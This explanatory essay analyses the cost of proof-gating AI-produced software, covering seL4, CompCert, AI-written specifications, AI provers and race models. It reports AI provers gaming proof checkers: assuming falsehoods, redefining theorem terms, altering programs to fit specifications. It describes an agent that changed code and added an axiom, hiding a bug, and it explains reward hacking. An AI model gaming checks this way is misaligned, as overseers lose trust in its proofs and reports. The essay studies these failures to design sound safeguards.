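The effort depended less on the size of a change than on how many existing assumptions it broke. Single-use reply permissions affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof, because the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in places where it never had. The effort figures combine revising specifications, adding invariants and repairing proofs. Better automatic provers would mainly reduce the effort of repairing proofs.

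Verification also saves some maintenance. Klein and colleagues note that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are a frequent kind of change. A fair comparison would subtract the cost of finding and repairing those bugs, but the team did not estimate it.

seL4's success increased the work of maintaining its proofs, because users wanted it on more processors and with more features, particularly after its open-source release in 2014. *Adapting to demand*, an account by its proof engineers, says that they had moved from building proofs about a fairly stable system to adapting old proofs to "rapid and sometimes radical changes". On the seL4 mailing list, a developer described updating the proof as significant but sustainable work, and said that some new features had waited a long time on an unverified experimental branch.

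Users who insist on the verified version may therefore get a slower product. In 2014 the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a short message between programs, while the fastest unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but said this didn't mean anyone would, since the gains were usually small and each optimisation added work.

### A cheaper case: the CompCert compiler

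CompCert translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that it took 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and about three person-years. Ten per cent of the lines define the meaning of the programming languages involved, 14 per cent contain the compiler's algorithms and 76 per cent contain the proof.

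The compiled program must behave as the source program does, unless the source program does something undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array. This central requirement is easy to state, but it depends on a formal account of what every C program means. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of computer-science conferences, that defining a realistic meaning for C was one of the first challenges. Leroy calls checking the formal account against language standards and common practice "perhaps the most delicate issue".

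CompCert probably cost less than seL4 partly because the C standard already described much of what the compiler had to do. Its structure also helped, because a compiler works in separate passes and Leroy could verify each one on its own and then combine the results, whereas the parts of an operating-system kernel depend heavily on one another. An AI system's developer might save effort in the same way by dividing its work into stages with clear interfaces.

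CompCert kept growing, however. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reported 50,000 lines and four person-years, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. Some of that growth came from new features, so it doesn't measure upkeep alone.

### Specifications written by AI

AI systems can now write specifications, which could save much of this labour. Yang and colleagues tested six language models on 164 small programming problems. Each model received a description and a correct program and had to write a specification in Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every correct example (about 756 per problem on average) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect ones.

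Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications (28 per cent) passing, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had only two. The low scores reflect weak proving as well as bad specifications, so some of the specifications that failed may be correct. When Yang and colleagues ran the correct examples against specifications written and reviewed by human experts, the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164 problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The human specifications took several person-weeks, perhaps an hour or two for each small function.

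Yang and colleagues gave the models correct programs, but a gate also has to deal with faulty ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. A verification tool then checked the program against that specification.

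A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail, but Wang and colleagues found that faulty programs could pass for two reasons. Some specifications were too weak to rule out the error, like the hospital's first attempt. In other cases, the model had copied the program's faulty behaviour into the specification. Suppose the hospital's program ignores every allergy after the first. The model might specify that the program must check the first allergy in the record, and the proof would then succeed. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem, even when the model had to work out the requirements before seeing the program.

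Wang and colleagues also compared these specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons about a program in ordinary language. HoarePrompt better predicted whether a program met its requirements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to formal specifications, because the researchers counted every failed verification as a judgment that the program was wrong, even if the tool had only failed to complete a proof. Still, a buyer may learn less from a proof against an unreviewed AI-written specification than it appears.

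*Spec-Harness* (2026), a study of specifications for Java programs, notes that a proof is also worthless if the model has silently altered the program to fit the specification, which existing methods don't check for. The gate would have to compare the program in the proof with the one awaiting release. The study also notes that experts are still needed to tell substantial specifications from trivial ones, and they cannot review thousands of specifications.

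Tests written by people can do part of that work. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 110 programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or too strong, even though the program passed verification. The tests exposed these errors, the model tried again, and only two programs remained unsolved. This result is much more encouraging than the others, but people had to supply tests that covered the relevant mistakes. The hospital's pharmacists could write such tests without learning logic, but they would have to think to include amoxicillin in them.

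### Who pays in a race

A firm has to pay for the first version of a specification before it can sell a gated product. If the work takes six months, a rival without gating could sign up customers in the meantime. Klein (2016), in *Proof Engineering*, estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as high-quality conventional software for embedded systems, and argued that it had to become cheaper because "economic pressure wins over time".

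The cost then recurs with each new version. At the rates recorded for seL4, an optimisation that takes a day to build takes another two or three days to verify. One engineer doing both jobs would finish one such change while a rival without proof-gating finished three or four. A larger team could keep pace, at three or four times the labour cost. This would matter little to a firm that rarely changes its product, but AI companies often release new features every few weeks.

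Rivals may also benefit from the work without paying for it. Customers and auditors need to read a specification to know what the proof guarantees, and once the firm publishes it, competitors can copy it. Suppose five vendors sell allergy checkers, and a good specification with its drug table would take six person-years to write and be worth two person-years to each vendor. Together they would gain ten person-years of value from six of work. But a vendor that wrote it alone would lose four, while the others would gain two each. If all five split the work equally, each would contribute 1.2 person-years and come out ahead by 0.8.

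Copying a specification saves little of the total cost while proofs are expensive. Someone who copied seL4's abstract specification in 2009 would have saved four person-months and still faced years of proof work. If AI makes proofs cheap, the specification becomes a larger share of the total cost, so copying it saves proportionally more. That could make it more tempting to wait for somebody else to write the specification.

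### Sharing the cost

Free copying is a problem for the firm that pays first, but it also means an industry needs to do the work only once. Trustworthy Systems publishes seL4 and its proofs as open-source software, so anyone can build on them. CompCert's proof applies to every program the compiler compiles, so if a developer has proved that a C program meets some requirement, the compiled version meets it too, without a new proof about the compiler.

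Reuse also saves work within a project. The seL4 team had already proved that the code matched the abstract specification, so it could use that much simpler specification to prove integrity, the property that programs cannot change data without authorisation. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimated for a proof directly about the code.

Specifications of standard formats are especially suitable for sharing. Every vendor has to read these formats in the same way, so a vendor gives away little by sharing the specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents turn written descriptions of network protocols into formal specifications, and another tool uses those to generate verified code for reading messages. It has produced code for 20 standard formats, including those used to look up internet addresses.

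Someone still has to fund this work. Researchers at public institutions did much of the work on seL4 and CompCert, and a French public research agency supported CompCert. Neither project is evidence that competing firms would have organised the funding themselves. Upkeep also needs continuing support. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) describes a community of developers, researchers, adopters and supporters around the kernel nearly two decades after the work began.

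Shared specifications help least with the features that distinguish one product from another. Hospitals could share a table of which drugs trigger which allergies, but each might still want its own rule about mild intolerances. If a vendor invents an assistant that also adjusts doses, no shared specification will exist at first, so the vendor must write its own or release the feature without a gate. Buyers also have to check that a shared proof applies to their own system. The seL4 security proofs, for instance, hold only if the system's designer configures the kernel in particular ways.

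A mistake in a shared specification affects everyone who uses it. If a shared drug table omits a newly approved antibiotic, every hospital that relies on the table misses the same warnings, although a single correction can fix the problem for all of them.

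## How far AI-produced proofs lower the cost

The seL4 team wrote its C code in two person-months and spent years on the proof. In 2026, AI systems can write many kinds of proof for a few dollars or less. But people still have to decide what to prove, and AI is also making ungated software cheaper to write.

### How an AI prover works

An AI prover is usually a language model connected to a proof checker. The model generates a proof and the checker tests it. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

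*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that has a model write proofs for the proof assistant Rocq and retry when they fail. After each failure, Aria shows the model the line where the proof broke, Rocq's error message and the statement left to prove at that point. The model can see its earlier attempts and retry up to 30 times. Some proof commands can search forever without reporting an error, so Aria stops any command after five minutes and shows the model where the proof got stuck.

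*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming contest problem in which a program reverses the digits of a number, turning 123 into 321. The program tracks the digits left to process and the result so far, moving from (123, 0) through (12, 3) and (1, 32) to (0, 321). The proof uses the invariant that continuing from the current pair always leads to the same final answer, so it doesn't have to try every input. The invariant is true at the start and each step preserves it, so once no digits remain, the result so far must be the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof. It wrote about 150 lines of Lean in about two minutes and needed three official checks.

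Models seem to solve many more problems when they can read the proof checker's errors. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, the best model without feedback solved just under 20 per cent of the problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4, which could read the checker's errors and use search tools, solved 44 per cent. It used about two million tokens (fragments of words) per problem, roughly three to eight times as many as the models without feedback. The two results come from different models, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

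Earlier provers, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), relied on specially trained models or on search procedures that people had designed. Kan and colleagues list eight earlier systems for Rocq, which proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. Aria instead uses Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, and lets it choose its own approach.

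### Trusting the checker instead of the prover

Kan and colleagues sum up the advantage of this arrangement as "Trust is free". Rocq's kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to judge how reliable the model is, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. But this works only if the prover can't change anything except the proof.

Language models sometimes produce output that can pass a proof checker without proving the required result. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on verified programming, had to screen for several such tricks. A model can make the checker assume something false, from which any statement follows, or replace the required result with one that is always true.

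Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, describes a subtler trick, which is to redefine a term used in the theorem. The greatest element of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other element. If the prover redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", the theorem is worded the same but is much easier to prove.

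Serbanuta and colleagues block such changes by requiring the theorem, and the machine-generated Lean code around it, to match the original byte for byte. They allow a proof to depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and they recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. These checks are mechanical and cheap to run, and a gate is unsafe without them.

The results can depend on how strict the checks are. Lwin tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection of proof problems from software repositories. Running within Lwin's system, the model solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules but only 88 under a stricter rule about axioms. Proofs can fail the stricter rule if they rely on results that a repository's developers left unproved, or on computations outside Lean's kernel. A firm that buys "proved" software should therefore ask which rule the seller applied.

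### Verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In September 2025 they reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent.

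The Lean figures soon went out of date. Some of the tasks came from CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, and the nine models together had solved only 8 per cent of those. In May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*) tested newer AI agents on CLEVER. They judged 80 of its reference specifications arguably wrong. The agents produced proved programs for up to 92 per cent of the sound ones. Even if every success in 2025 had been on a sound specification, the 2025 rate on those would have been only about 16 per cent.

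The most detailed cost figures come from work on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems with expert-reviewed specifications. Its creators reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 could prove a given program correct for 14 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

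Part of this improvement came from easier conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus, whereas Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean, could test drafts without limit and could submit up to 40 versions. But Opus 5.5 also proved all but one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus, which suggests the switch to Lean was not the main reason for the improvement.

Cheaper models can do most of this work. Serbanuta and colleagues reran the whole benchmark with GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and gave Opus 5.5 only the theorems Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the rest. The recorded cost was 48 cents per proof, though the true cost was somewhat higher because some of Luna's sessions left no usage record. The median time rose to 32 minutes. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it attempted, while its successor,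 Haiku 5.5, proved all ten for about 48 cents each.

The tasks in VeriSoftBench are closer to professional work, since they include parts of compilers and type systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of the 100 tasks for $69 without Lwin's system and all 100 for $62 with it.

These results suggest that a gate for small programs would now rarely reject correct code because the prover failed to find a proof. But they probably overstate how smoothly a gate would run in practice, because the statements in both benchmarks were already known to have proofs. When a proof search fails on new code, the developer does not know whether a proof exists.

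A proved program can also be useless for reasons its specification doesn't cover. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks, with code whose running time grows exponentially with input size. Such a program might process ten items instantly but never finish processing a hundred.

### Proofs about larger systems

At the start of 2026, AI still helped little with the largest proof projects. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) described proof work on seL4 as largely human-driven. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two reasoning models failing to prove a representative seL4 theorem.

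By July, Kan and colleagues had used Aria with Claude Opus 4.7 to prove 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Experts can spend days on a single lemma, whereas Aria took 5.4 minutes on average and 4.7 hours on the slowest. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

But experts had already designed these projects and split them into lemmas, and Aria only had to replace proofs that the researchers had deleted. The model might have seen the originals in training, though Kan and colleagues reply that Aria's nontrivial proofs differ from them. Aria also proved 72 lemmas from a part of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean, although Rocq proofs of them existed.

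Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. They had no existing proof to reconstruct. Their main theorem covers everything from the processor's instructions to the text on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

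The project took 102 days. If both researchers worked full-time, they spent just under seven person-months on it, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof and its tools. The two theorems differ too much for an exact comparison. The xv6 proof covers interrupts, several processors and a file system, which makes it harder in some respects than the original seL4 proof. But it does not show that programs can't read each other's secrets, or that the system ever responds. A version of xv6 that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the real one to confirm that it produces output.

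The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also paid to rent computers. At an illustrative $10,000 per person-month, their time would have cost about $67,000, more than 20 times as much as the subscriptions. A firm might pay far more for computation, because the agents processed about 174 billion tokens of input, and paying by the token can cost much more than a flat-rate subscription.

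Most of the human effort went into design. Many of the 6,058 prompts that Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed were only a few words long, but the long ones told the agents which abstractions to use. When the researchers did not fully understand a problem, the agents could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then threw the work away and wrote a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three such attempts. In another case, an agent that could not prove a function correct changed the function's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it had not noticed.

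Keeping the proof up to date was much easier than for seL4, where even a small optimisation took two or three days to verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took 12 hours, because the new code included an extra check and the specification also had to change.

It is still uncertain how well these results carry over to commercial products. Few vendors have staff who could direct a project like the xv6 proof, and xv6 is a teaching system with no customers demanding new features. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the company that built their verifier, have used it on blockchain software since June 2026, but the prices they report are for contest problems.

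### Mathematics

AI provers have also advanced quickly in mathematics. PutnamBench contains 672 formalised problems from a university mathematics competition. According to Bursuc and colleagues, Seed-Prover solved just over half of them in August 2025. By October 2026, Lwin had solved all 672 with Claude Opus 5 at an average cost of $4.72 per problem. About a quarter of that paid for a separate AI reviewer, which looked for changed statements and hidden assumptions.

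Solving research problems can be cheap too, though the reported costs are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten results would cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, took it as the cost of each one. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on problems it failed to solve.

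On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took equally long, each family of results took the equivalent of about 32 hours, which is still very little computing for a piece of mathematical research.

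Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version in Lean, a proof checker. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

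These successes show that AI can find hard proofs, but they are weak evidence of what it costs to gate a product. A mathematical theorem needs no world model and its statement rarely changes, whereas the hospital's drug table and allergy checker keep changing.

### What remains to pay

Suppose a gate costs 100 units, of which 60 pay for proof search and 40 for writing and reviewing specifications. If proof search becomes 100 times cheaper, the gate costs

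60/100 + 40 = 40.6 units.

Even free proofs would leave a cost of 40, so better provers alone can never make this gate more than 2.5 times cheaper. In general, if proof search accounts for a share *s* of the cost and becomes *f* times cheaper, the fraction that remains is *s*/*f* + (1 − *s*). The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Proof search becomes | Total if search was 60 of 100 | Total if search was 98 of 100 |
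| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times cheaper | 46 | 11.8 |
| 100 times cheaper | 40.6 | 3.0 |
| free | 40 | 2 |

The right-hand column resembles seL4, where the abstract specification took less than 2 per cent of the verification effort. Cheap proofs would greatly reduce the total cost of a project like that. For small programs, specification may already be most of the cost. The expert specifications that Yang and colleagues used took perhaps an hour or two for each function. If an expert's hour costs $100 and the proof costs $1.20, proof search is only about 1 per cent of the total, and another hundredfold fall in its price would save $1.19.

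Cheaper proofs can also lower the cost of writing specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification that they expected to be wrong. The proof failed at exactly the cases they had overlooked, so they could then correct the specification. Few teams could have afforded to work this way when each attempt took an expert weeks.

Human review of what has been proved remains hard to avoid. At one point the agents working on xv6 had proved that its file system survived crashes, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover data from before the crash. An agent had recorded this flaw in a long design document, but the researchers had not read to the end and learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished. To know exactly what the main theorem means in the final version, a reader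 must understand 4,627 lines of definitions and a much longer standard description of the processor. The operating system itself is only about 2,000 lines longer than those definitions.

### If ungated output gets cheaper too

A vendor deciding whether to install a gate compares its costs with those of rivals that have no gate, and AI is reducing the rivals' costs too. Suppose writing a feature costs 50 units and gating it adds the 100 units from the previous example.

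| | Ungated feature | Gated feature | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| Coding and proof search become 100 times cheaper | 0.5 | 41.1 | 82 |
| Specification work becomes 100 times cheaper as well | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the second row, the gate's price has fallen by more than half, but a gated feature now costs 82 times as much as an ungated one.

Whether that ratio matters depends on how vendors compete. If a hospital pays 1,000 units for the feature, the gate's share of the price falls from 10 per cent to about 4, and the vendor has little reason to care how cheap the code was. But if vendors compete to release as many features as possible on a fixed budget, the ratio matters a great deal. Before costs fall, a vendor with 150 units can release one gated feature or three ungated ones. Afterwards, it can release three gated features or 300 ungated ones.

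The example's enormous ratio arises only when rivals release AI-written code that nobody has examined. Suppose instead that their staff still review and test the code, which takes 20 units per feature, and that AI does nothing to reduce this. An ungated feature then costs 20.5 units. A gated one costs 41.1 if the proof replaces this work and 61.1 if the vendor does both, so it is two or three times as expensive.

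Proof repair also adds time to a release. Suppose an agent builds a change in an hour. If repairing the proof takes 35 minutes, as in the median xv6 update, a gated release takes about 1.6 times as long as an ungated one. If the change also affects the specification and the repair takes 12 hours, as in the slowest update, a gated release takes 13 times as long.

The objection is therefore strongest when competing firms release unreviewed code and often change what their products do. The gate's relative cost then falls only if the cost of specification work falls faster than the cost of coding.

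### Why developers might build provers anyway

AI companies have a reason to improve provers even if none of their customers want a gate. Developers often train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the task is to write a sorting program and the reward depends on five test lists, a program that has memorised the five answers earns the full reward. It would not earn the reward if that required a proof that the program sorts every possible list correctly.

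David Dalrymple, who directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, made this argument in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). He said that leading AI companies were eager for new and challenging training tasks, and that feedback from a trusted proof checker was much harder to hack than feedback from tests. He expected many of the abilities his programme needed to arrive by default, and ARIA dropped a plan to pay for specialised AI systems. Ordinary programming assistants have since succeeded at proving theorems, which fits his forecast, though their success doesn't show how much of their training used proof checkers.

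Rewarding a model for meeting specifications works less well when the specifications are flawed. A model trained this way on CLEVER would learn from a set of specifications of which half are arguably wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions and judged roughly 9 per cent of the specifications too weak. Training on weak specifications could teach a model to look for loopholes, which is the opposite of what a gate's operator wants.

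This incentive also leads companies to fund only part of what a gate needs. A company can train a prover on mathematics and contest problems, for which specifications already exist, without working out what a hospital's allergy checker should do. A company that owns a powerful prover may also still release unproved work. OpenAI released its October manuscripts while more than half of the main results had no formal proof. That was reasonable in mathematics, where a published mistake does little damage before someone corrects it, but a mistaken payment or prescription can do harm at once.

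## When a racing firm will accept the cost

A gate slows down the firm that installs it, which lowers the firm's chance of winning a race. Several mathematical models describe how much of that chance a firm will give up for a lower risk of disaster. The models are heavily simplified, but we can use them to make a rough estimate of how short the delay must be for firms to install a gate without a rule requiring it.

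### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

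A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If µ is 10, a team can usually take complete precautions without losing its place. Reducing the points lost to precautions by a factor of ten has the same effect as multiplying µ by ten, so a gate that lowers the score only slightly corresponds to a large µ.

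In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε has to weigh two effects:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

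Cutting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the teams keep cutting until the two are equal:

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if they could agree on full precautions.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to *s* − Δ or lower. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the second team gains by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses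 a safety level of only 0.3, and a disaster follows 70 per cent of the time.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams cut safety more. The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
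| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more can lead teams to cut safety precautions. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has to cut them, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to panic. But this result depends a good deal on the model's assumption that teams choose once and cannot respond to one another.

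### Two firms and one gate

A gate is closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a sliding scale of precautions. In an example with illustrative numbers, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. If they are level, each wins half the time. If only one firm gates, it wins 40 per cent of the time and its rival wins 60 per cent. An ungated winning product then has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize, while a gated one has a 2 per cent chance.

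If neither firm gates, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. If both gate, each expects 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one gates, it expects 0.4 × 0.98 × 100 = 39.2, and its rival expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54.

| One firm's payoff | Rival ungated | Rival gated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm ungated | 45 | 54 |
| Firm gated | 39.2 | 49 |

These payoffs make the choice a prisoner's dilemma, so neither firm gates.

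A cheaper gate changes this. Let the gate cost a share *c* of winning chance. Against an ungated rival, gating pays if

(0.5 − *c*) × 98 > 45,

which means that *c* must be below 4.1 points. Against a gated rival, keeping the gate pays if

49 > (0.5 + *c*) × 90,

which means that *c* must be below 4.4 points.

A gate that costs less than 4.1 points therefore needs no rule, because each firm will install it whatever the other does. Above 4.4 points, each firm will skip it whatever the other does, and only a rule that binds both can keep both gates in place. Between the two limits, each firm wants to do what the other does. A credible announcement might be enough to keep both gates in place in that range, but the range is narrow.

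If only one firm gates, the overall risk of disaster falls from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10), compared with 2 per cent when both do. The lone gater thus achieves 40 per cent of the possible reduction, but it bears the cost while its rival profits. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule.

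Under a common rule, both firms slow down equally, so neither becomes less likely to win. Each gains 4 units however slow the gate is. But each firm still pays other costs, such as engineers' wages. If each spent more than 4 units on its specification, both would be better off without gates, and neither would have a selfish reason to support the rule.

The limits depend mainly on how much danger the gate removes. If an ungated winner avoids disaster with probability *u* and a gated winner with probability *g*, the limits are 50(*g* − *u*)/*g* points against an ungated rival and 50(*g* − *u*)/*u* points against a gated one.

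| Risk without and with the gate | Limit against an ungated rival | Limit against a gated rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.2% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% and 2% | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 50% and 10% | 22 points | 40 points |

A 10 per cent risk of losing everything is very high for an ordinary product. If the risk is 1 per cent, a firm will give up less than half a percentage point of its chance of winning. A check that takes a tenth of a second, like the one on Koomullil's file-handling agent, might well reduce that chance by less than this. Six months of specification work before launch would almost certainly reduce it by more.

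The firm acts on its estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the true risk is 10 per cent, but the managers think it is 3 per cent and that the gate would remove four-fifths of it, they will accept a cost of only about 1.2 points. Better evidence about the danger can therefore increase adoption as much as a faster prover can.

### When others bear the harm or share the prize

The example includes only the prize. If a disaster also does 300 units of harm to outsiders, their expected loss is 30 units when neither firm gates and 6 when both do. Gating by both firms therefore saves outsiders 24 units, while the firms together gain 8. Since the firms ignore the benefit to outsiders, they will turn down many gates that are worth having overall.

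If the winner had to compensate the outsiders in full, an ungated victory would be worth 60 and a gated one 92. The limits would rise to about 17 and 27 points, and both firms would install the 10-point gate without a rule requiring it. However, a firm that has just lost its prize may not have 300 units to pay. A firm in that position would take less care than these figures suggest, because bankruptcy caps its loss.

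Firms would also accept a higher cost if losing were less damaging. In the original example, the loser gets nothing. If the winner had to give the loser 40 of its 100 units, the limits would rise to 10.5 and 16.2 points, both again high enough for the 10-point gate.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply this idea to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, AI firms promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the firms value those causes, a loser gets something it cares about from a rival's success, so enmity falls. Let the winner donate a share τ, and let *d* be the firms' enmity towards the donations, from 0 (as good as their own profits) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

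(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

If the winner gives away half its profits and *d* is 0.4, this factor is 0.625. The leader with a gap of 0.3 could then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. They suggest it should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm commits alone. Enforcement is the weak point, because a winner with enormous profits might be able to obstruct the courts meant to collect the money.

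### More competitors

With five evenly matched firms instead of two, each wins only 20 per cent of the time, and the limits in the example fall in proportion, from 4.1 and 4.4 points to 1.6 and 1.8. But the gate may still lower a firm's chance of winning by as much as it did with two. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small cut in safety adds ε/µ to a team's chance of winning however many teams compete. A gate that lowered a firm's chance of winning by 3 points would be acceptable to each of two rivals, but not to any of five.

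*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to bring disaster when it arrives.

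They also find that a firm expects to profit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. A company in that position could sincerely call for a rule requiring gates and still release ungated products until the rule took effect.

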